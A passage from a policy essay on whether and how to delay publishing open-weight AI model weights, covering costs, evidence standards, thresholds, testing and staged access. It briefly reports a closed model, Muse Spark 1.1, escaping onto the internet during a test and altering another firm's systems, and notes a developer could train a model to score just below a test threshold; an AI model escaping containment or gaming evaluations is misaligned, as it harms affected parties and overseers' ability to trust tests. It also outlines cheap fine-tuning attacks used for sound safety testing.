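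The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study the general problem in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company learns about a risky technology both by expanding its use and by letting time pass. The company can't undo an expansion, so holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later. It may also gain more from success than society does, or suffer less from failure. They prove that a regulator can get the best worst-case result by capping how far the company may expand in each period and revising the cap as information arrives.

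That supports caution, but it applies only loosely to open weights. A host can add customers gradually and stop if something goes wrong. Open weights go from a few organisations to everyone in a day, so a speed limit can't work unless the developer publishes smaller versions first. Koh and Sanguanmoo also note that a side effect may become visible only after some time. If it also requires wide use of altered copies, keeping the model hosted will not reveal it, however long the delay.

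Waiting also causes irreversible losses. *Investing in climate change adaptation and mitigation*, a review of economic studies, describes two opposing kinds of irreversibility. Greenhouse gases accumulate permanently, which is a reason to cut emissions early, but money spent on cutting them can't be recovered, which is a reason to learn more first. Similarly, a startup that closes during a delay doesn't reopen when the weights are released, and a company that has built its product on a Chinese model may never switch back. These losses, which are much smaller than those from an epidemic but far more likely, belong in *C*.

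### Who has to prove what

With inputs this uncertain, the result often depends on who has to supply the evidence. An AI Frontiers essay argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce by less harmful means. It holds that a restriction needs confident evidence and that most arguments for keeping frontier models closed rely on speculation. The open letter that Microsoft published similarly favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." *Beyond the Binary* would instead require credible evidence that people can manage the risks before opening a model, and it warns that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake.

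It is partly reasonable to demand confidence in the estimates. The earlier tables show that a person who is free to choose *H* can justify almost any wait, and someone who picks the most frightening of several guesses will overestimate the danger. But poor evidence doesn't make a risk smaller. A 1% chance counts the same in the formula whether it comes from good data or an honest guess. A test is more likely to change the guess than the estimate based on good data, which is a reason to run one.

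A standard of evidence that requires observed harm fails for rare disasters, and with open weights the first convincing evidence of harm would come too late. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that nine successful launches preceded the Challenger space shuttle disaster and helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a broader view of evidence, which includes modelling, simulation and adversarial testing. By that standard, worst-case fine-tuning, which OpenAI used on gpt-oss, can produce strong evidence without anyone being harmed. AI Frontiers' demand is reasonable if such a test can satisfy it. The essay also claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which is no longer tenable for hacking.

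Casper and his co-authors distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone the first kind. They think it is a reason to adopt the second kind, such as outside risk assessments and incident reports, because these rules produce the missing evidence and impose little burden. Compulsory testing is the second kind, while a compulsory waiting period looks more like the first because it bans publication for a time.

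The two sides are closer on testing than their rhetoric suggests. AI Frontiers would accept requiring frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI, and document their decision. Anthropic also wants tests before release. Both still have to decide what to do when a result is worrying but inconclusive. Thinking Machines would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, but it hasn't decided how uncertainty should affect that choice.

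A developer that wants to skip the first few weeks of testing should have to explain why, since those weeks cause little loss and provide the most information. After that, losses continue at the same rate while testing usually reveals less, so anyone who wants to prolong the delay should have to justify it.

### Who pays and who is protected

The formula adds together gains and losses that fall on different people. A delay may protect anyone who could be attacked, including people who never use AI. The losses fall mostly on people who need the weights and have no good substitute.

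The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would push startups towards a few closed services, at prices set by the companies that want the restrictions. Gomes makes a similar argument about poorer countries, citing a study that found 49 public cloud regions with AI chips in the United States and China combined, and 52 in the rest of the world. People in countries without these chips can still download a small open model and run it on an ordinary server.

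Gomes also thinks restriction drives people towards unsupervised tools. His evidence includes a $160 million chip-smuggling network and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned AI tools. Neither is about delayed weights, so the evidence is only suggestive. He expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more users where they can be audited. A hosted model could do the same while the weights are delayed, if poorer users could afford it.

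Counting in dollars makes some of these losses look small. A Kenyan clinic that can pay very little for a model adds very little to *C*, even if its patients lose a lot. An assessor can correct for this by giving more weight to losses among poorer people. Suppose a delay costs rich-country users $500 million and poor-country users $100 million. Giving the poor-country losses triple weight raises the total from $600 million to $800 million and the break-even *H* by a third. But the same weights have to apply to the harm, or the comparison will be biased. An epidemic would probably hit countries with weak health systems hardest, so weighting could raise *H* by more than it raises *C*.

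A developer bears only a fraction of the harm from misuse, which gives it a reason to publish the weights too soon. If it sells access to the hosted model during the delay, it also has a reason to publish them too late. These biases would cancel out only by luck, so a developer's confidence in its chosen date is weak evidence that the date is right.

### The gap between what companies have and what the public can use

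A different objection is that holding a model back leaves the company with abilities that nobody outside understands. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, notes that Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February and still hadn't released it to the public four months later. It argues that companies shouldn't delay public access unless they also slow development and internal use.

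The essay focuses mainly on AI systems that do AI research. If a company uses a badly behaved model to build its successor, the successor may inherit the problem, and it may be too late to intervene by the time anyone considers releasing it. A long gap between internal and public use also means that governments and voters react to older systems while a few people have sole use of the strongest ones. The essay argues that letting selected partners use the model, as Anthropic did, helps less than full public use, which does more to reveal what a model can do and to make people aware of it.

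This is a serious objection to keeping a model entirely private, but a weaker one to delaying the release of its weights. If the developer hosts the model for everyone from the first day, the public can see what it does and use it for most purposes, but still lacks the control that comes with holding the weights. Delaying the weights while hosting the model therefore leaves power more concentrated than publishing them would, but hides much less about the state of the technology than keeping the model private.

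The objection applies fully when the developer offers the public nothing. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, amid a push within the industry to slow down increasingly autonomous systems until safety measures catch up. If a company uses a withheld model to develop the next one, the public falls further behind for as long as the delay lasts. Such delays are also expensive for the company. A commentary that Willison (2026) quoted in June points out that labs recover much of the cost of training a frontier model in the first few months after release, so every week of delay matters. A developer that offers hosted access while it delays releasing the weights avoids most of that loss.

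Some of the essay's concessions strengthen the case for delaying weights in particular. According to the essay, delaying public access reduces misuse in the short run, has an unclear effect over the next one to five years, and probably makes things worse after that. Plausibly the biggest drawback of public access, in the essay's view, is that it speeds up other companies' AI research. A host can try to block such use, as Anthropic has begun to do, but a developer that has published the weights can't. People who mainly fear a rapid acceleration in AI could therefore accept the essay's argument for prompt public access and still want the developer to hold back the weights.

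## Setting terms that make a delay cheaper

Two delays of the same length can do very different amounts of harm. Anyone proposing a delay has to decide which models it covers, how long it lasts, what evidence can end or extend it, who gets access in the meantime, and what happens if nobody finds a problem.

### Which models the delay covers

*Beyond the Binary* notes that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times as large as others. A delay that covered all of them would hold back projects like Sunflower, the Ugandan translation model, while giving very little protection. Covering only models above some level of dangerous ability makes more sense, but that level will have to change over time.

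If a regulator had fixed the capability threshold for delays in May 2026 at the score of the best closed model on Epoch AI's index, the best open models would have reached it in about seven months. After that, the rule would have covered even open models that were no more capable than those people could already download.

A relative threshold applies to a model only if it beats the best published weights by a set margin on a dangerous capability, so the threshold rises automatically as open models improve. On ExploitBench, K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 8 percentage points, and GLM-5.3 then beat K3 by 22. A 10-point margin would have let K3 through and held GLM-5.3 for a closer look, which seems right. The weakness is that small gains can add up without triggering a delay. Five releases that each gained 8 points would raise the best open score from 24% to 64%. A fixed ceiling would catch that, provided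 someone is responsible for reviewing it every six months or so.

Foreign developers are harder to cover. A company that delays its own model can at least promise to end the delay once anyone else publishes equivalent weights. A government can try to apply its rule to foreign developers, but the United States has so far left out even its own open-weight developers.

### The American review and its exemption

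According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an early draft of the June 2026 executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, while the final version has a voluntary 30-day review. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the resulting framework doesn't clearly define which closed models count as state of the art or as national security risks. The framework also rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after their release.

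The exemption may not last. On the day officials previewed the framework, they told industry they were considering adding open-weight models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a plan to include them once they reach frontier-level capabilities. The administration still hadn't published the framework on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed its coverage among the things outsiders couldn't establish.

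Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exemption is a mistake. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that they should face the same review as closed ones. One of his examples is Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another firm's systems. MacCarthy argues that Meta's plan to publish the next version's weights is no reason to excuse it from rigorous testing.

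This is his best argument. A model that misbehaves unprompted endangers ordinary customers who leave its safeguards on, and testing the published version can reveal the problem. His answer to the objection that users can remove an open model's safeguards is less convincing. He points out that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, but a host can at least close a customer's account. A better answer is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves and test the model without them.

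MacCarthy also thinks the government could enforce a ban on models that fail, because Hugging Face and the big cloud companies would have to comply. Enforcement would work better for a model like K3, which needs 16 expensive chips, than for one that fits on a gaming card. He would make compliance a condition of foreign models' access to the American market, and he hopes for cooperation with China. Because the present framework is voluntary, it was never likely to reach Chinese labs, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out.

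The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that a review suits closed models because the developer controls the version and customers' access to it, whereas others can alter an open model outside the developer's control once it is published. That is true, but the weights on publication day are at least as well defined as a hosted model, and every altered copy starts from them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems. Like the charge of protecting incumbents, this objection counts more against a waiting period than against a test that covers both open and closed models.

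Any threshold is more burdensome when it is secret. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the American threshold is classified and that the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate." Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* fear that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The government has a reason to keep some test tasks secret, since developers could otherwise train for them, but it has much less reason to hide who must take the test and how long it lasts.

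### The length and the end date

The delay period should start when outside testers receive the weights, which can be before the public launch. GLM-5.3's four outside testers took up to nine weeks to publish. If they had started four weeks before launch, customers would have waited about five weeks after launch for the same evidence.

A delay with a known end date costs less than an open-ended delay of the same length. Suppose a startup can build its product on an older model now, then spend $100,000 redoing the work when the new weights arrive. If it knows the weights will arrive in nine weeks, it may prefer to wait. If nobody will give a date, it will probably pay for the work twice or build on a Chinese model and keep using it.

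The Manhattan Institute thinks one of the main reasons developers build on Chinese models is that American open releases are unpredictable, because they are voluntary and one-off. It proposes a safe harbour that would give labs antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled open releases. A lab would commit to the schedule before anyone knew which model was due or how profitable it was, so it would find it harder to keep postponing the release.

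The terms of the trade would need to close several gaps. A lab could meet the schedule by releasing a model nobody wants, unless "capable" is defined as something like equal to the best open model at the time. The independent risk evaluation before each release needs its own deadline, or it could cause the open-ended delay the schedule is meant to prevent. The antitrust protection should also exclude agreements about release dates, because rivals could otherwise agree to hold back together. A lab that doesn't want the protection would have no obligation to release anything.

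### Evidence that ends or extends the wait

Testing before release usually burdens outsiders less than a waiting period does, because much of it can happen before the model is on sale. It can also cover altered copies of the model. A waiting period is useful mostly for finishing tests that run past the launch date and for whatever defenders do in that time.

Few developers of open models do the relevant tests. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They judged each family against "proportional evaluation" criteria they had designed for risks that tests of closed models miss. Only one family met the first four criteria, PE1 to PE4, and most met none. A rule that only made these developers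 wait would probably have delayed releases by months and produced very little evidence.

Tampering is the risk that most obviously sets open weights apart. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the review, has written with colleagues that testers should attack a model as a downloader could, by fine-tuning it, merging it with other models, removing parts of it or compressing it. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines did something similar for Inkling, which it doesn't describe as a frontier model.

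These tests can be short, though a thorough set takes a lot of computing power. Outside attempts to break tamper-resistant models have typically succeeded within several hundred training steps. Even an attack that takes thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Testers should also give the model search tools and documents. Casper's team cites an experiment in which a model that had never learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers supplied a textbook or paper.

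Since August 2025, the European Union has legally required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to manage risk without compromising innovation. When a release is delayed for evaluation, that means leaving out tests that couldn't change the release decision.

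The terms of a delay should name each test, who will run it, who will pay for it, when the report is due and what result would extend the wait. A developer that plans to monitor its hosted model for misuse for two months should likewise say what it will count and what number would make it reconsider. Only a new finding should justify an extension, because general unease will be present throughout the delay.

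### Who gets access during the wait

Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, each of which gives back some of what a delay takes away.

| Stage | What it gives back | What people still lack |
|---|---|---|
| API for a few vetted users | Defenders' head start; early outside testing | Almost everything, for everyone else |
| Monitored public API | Ordinary business use; behavioural research | Private use, a fixed copy, a choice of host, access to internals |
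| Hosted fine-tuning | Adaptation to a product or language; many fine-tuning studies | A model they can take elsewhere; access to internals |
| White-box access for vetted researchers | Interpretability and deeper audits, for those admitted | Access for rejected teams; all the commercial benefits of weights |
| Open weights | The rest, for anyone with the hardware | The months already lost |

The public API does more than any other stage to reduce what businesses lose from a delay, and it is also the easiest to provide. It helps researchers much less. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a paper from Georgetown University's policy centre CSET, found that researchers who used closed models almost only prompted them. Most of the studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights.

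Casper and colleagues expect a developer that offers hosted fine-tuning as a step towards open weights to leave customers' training data mostly unrestricted, so that it can see realistic misuse. That would improve the evidence, but it would also let a criminal build a harmful model and use it until someone noticed. It seems wiser to give vetted testers the unrestricted service and the public a filtered one.

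All the hosted stages leave customers with one seller, and a hospital that can't send data abroad gets little from any of them. A developer could partly fix this by licensing a few other hosts during the wait, including one or two in poorer countries, on condition that they monitor use. Customers would get some price competition and more control over where their data goes. But each extra host is another place from which someone could steal the weights.

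The more technical compromises are not ready. A developer can split a model between the customer's machine and its own, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the part the developer keeps, and the constant traffic between the two machines slows the model down. Computing on encrypted models is practical only up to tens of millions of weights, according to Casper and colleagues, and K3 is roughly 100,000 times too large for that.

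### Studying a model's internals remotely

Researchers can study a model's activations without downloading its weights if someone runs their code on the servers that host the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service led from Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation, does this for open models that most universities can't run. A researcher writes a short program that specifies where in the computation to read or change activations. The service runs the program on a shared copy of the model and sends back the requested values.

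A developer could offer the same remote access to a model whose weights are still private, either by entrusting a copy to such a service or by running similar software itself. This could help more researchers than publishing the weights would. In the earlier invented example of 100 safety projects, 20 needed a model's internals, eight of those had the hardware, and older models were inadequate for half of the eight. If the same share holds for all 20, remote access would help ten projects, while published weights alone would help four. At $3 per chip-hour, running one copy of a K3-sized model for nine weeks would cost about $73,000 before staff and engineering, which is little compared with almost any estimate of what a delay costs.

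The service has to stop users from copying the model out piece by piece. If each user could download one gigabyte a day, a single user would need over four years to extract K3's 1.56 terabytes, but a hundred accounts working together would need 16 days. The service would therefore still have to check who its users are and what their programs return. A tight cap would also prevent users from downloading the huge number of activations needed to train a sparse autoencoder, so they would have to train it on the service too.

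Researchers who share one copy of a model still lose some of the benefits of open weights. They can't freely alter the model's weights, though they can often add small sets of trained weights of their own. The operator can see what they are working on, and researchers can replicate a result later only if the operator keeps the same version available.

### Who chooses the researchers

Vetted access lets a developer choose who tests its model. Thinking Machines selected four organisations to test Inkling, assigning general misuse to Scale AI, vulnerable users to Handshake AI, weapons and hacking to FAR.AI, and loss of control to Apollo Research. Nothing suggests that they were lenient. But testers that hope to be invited back have a reason to be tactful, and outsiders can't know what testers the company didn't choose would have found.

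The most direct remedy would be to have a panel with no financial tie to the developer admit applicants under published criteria, drawing lots if too many qualify. The developer could keep a veto on security grounds but would have to explain each veto to the panel. The developer should also publish how many teams applied and how many were turned away.

Choosing the testers independently won't help much if the developer controls what they can report. Their contracts should let them publish without the developer's approval, after a short period for fixing anything dangerous. The contracts should also allow research that breaks the ordinary terms of service, such as trying to make the model misbehave.

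A government institute could fill the panel's role, but governments have favourites too. Axios found it unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access to models under the American framework. The panel should also choose participants before the programme starts, because if vetting takes up the first four weeks of a nine-week programme, participants lose nearly half of it.

### If nobody finds anything

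Thinking Machines says its stages don't automatically end in open weights. It plans to publish stop conditions later. Until it does, adopters face a delay with no end date and can't plan around it.

A developer can instead plan to publish the weights on a stated date unless a named finding prevents it. This suits models only modestly ahead of existing open ones, because little risk remains after a good set of tests and rivals will soon catch up. It suits a model far ahead in biology much less well, because a few tests that find no problems may not justify publication. The developer of such a model should say at the start that it may never release the weights.

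A developer can gain by giving testers access late, whether missing evidence leads to publication or extends the wait. The first rule benefits a developer that wants to publish, and the second benefits one that wants to remain the only host. The terms therefore have to depend on who is responsible for the missing evidence. Release should go ahead on schedule if an outside tester is late, but each day the developer is late should delay it by a day.

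A promise to publish is also easy to break when the model turns out to be profitable. A developer could bind itself by leaving a copy of the weights with a trusted third party, under a contract to publish them on the promised date unless a tester reports a finding listed in the contract. That creates one more copy to guard. It would be cheaper for the developer to agree by contract to refund early customers if the weights aren't published on time and no such finding explains why.

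### Terms for a hypothetical model

Suppose an American company has trained Alder, a model with 300 billion weights, and would otherwise publish the weights at launch on 18 January 2027. Alder scores 66% on ExploitBench, while the best open-weight model scores 54%. In biology, Alder is no better than existing open models. Under its terms, the company delays the weights of any model that leads the best open-weight model by more than 10 points in a dangerous skill, so Alder has to wait. The numbers and terms in this example are invented.

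| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The company publishes the terms and gives four outside teams the weights in private. An independent panel has already chosen 20 research groups. |
| 18 January | The public API and filtered hosted fine-tuning open, with a price cap until release. The research groups get remote access to the internals. |
| 8 February | Two test reports are due, including one on fine-tuned copies. |
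| 8 March | The other two reports are due. The company publishes all four, without details that would help attackers. |
| 15 March | The company publishes the weights unless a listed finding prevents it. |
| 10 May | Any extension ends. |

Three events can change the date:

- **Another developer catches up.** If someone publishes weights that score within 5 points of Alder on ExploitBench, and the testers have found no other danger, the company publishes within two weeks.
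- **A test crosses a line.** If a fine-tuned copy scores above 75%, about the level of the leading American models in July 2026, the weights stay private until 10 May at the latest. The same happens if Alder gives non-experts clearly more help with a pathogen than existing open models do.
- **The company is late.** If it gives a tester access five days late, the release moves by five days.

If the company gets an extension, then by 10 May it must either publish a repaired model that has passed the same test after fine-tuning, or announce that it will keep the weights private and explain why. Training the model to refuse more often doesn't count as a repair. If the extension was for hacking, defenders also get free access to Alder while it lasts. Any profit from hosting during that time goes towards fixing open-source software, so the company doesn't profit from prolonging the extension.

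If nothing goes wrong, the wait after launch is eight weeks. During that time, most businesses can use Alder and 20 research groups can study its internals, but firms that need a private or permanent copy have to wait. If these terms halve the monthly loss and triple the chance of finding a danger, compared with only hosting the model and watching, the harm needed to justify each month of waiting falls by five-sixths under the earlier break-even test.

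The 75% threshold is arbitrary, and a fine-tuned copy that scored 74% would be released. The testers should keep some of their tasks secret, because the company could otherwise train Alder to score just below the threshold.
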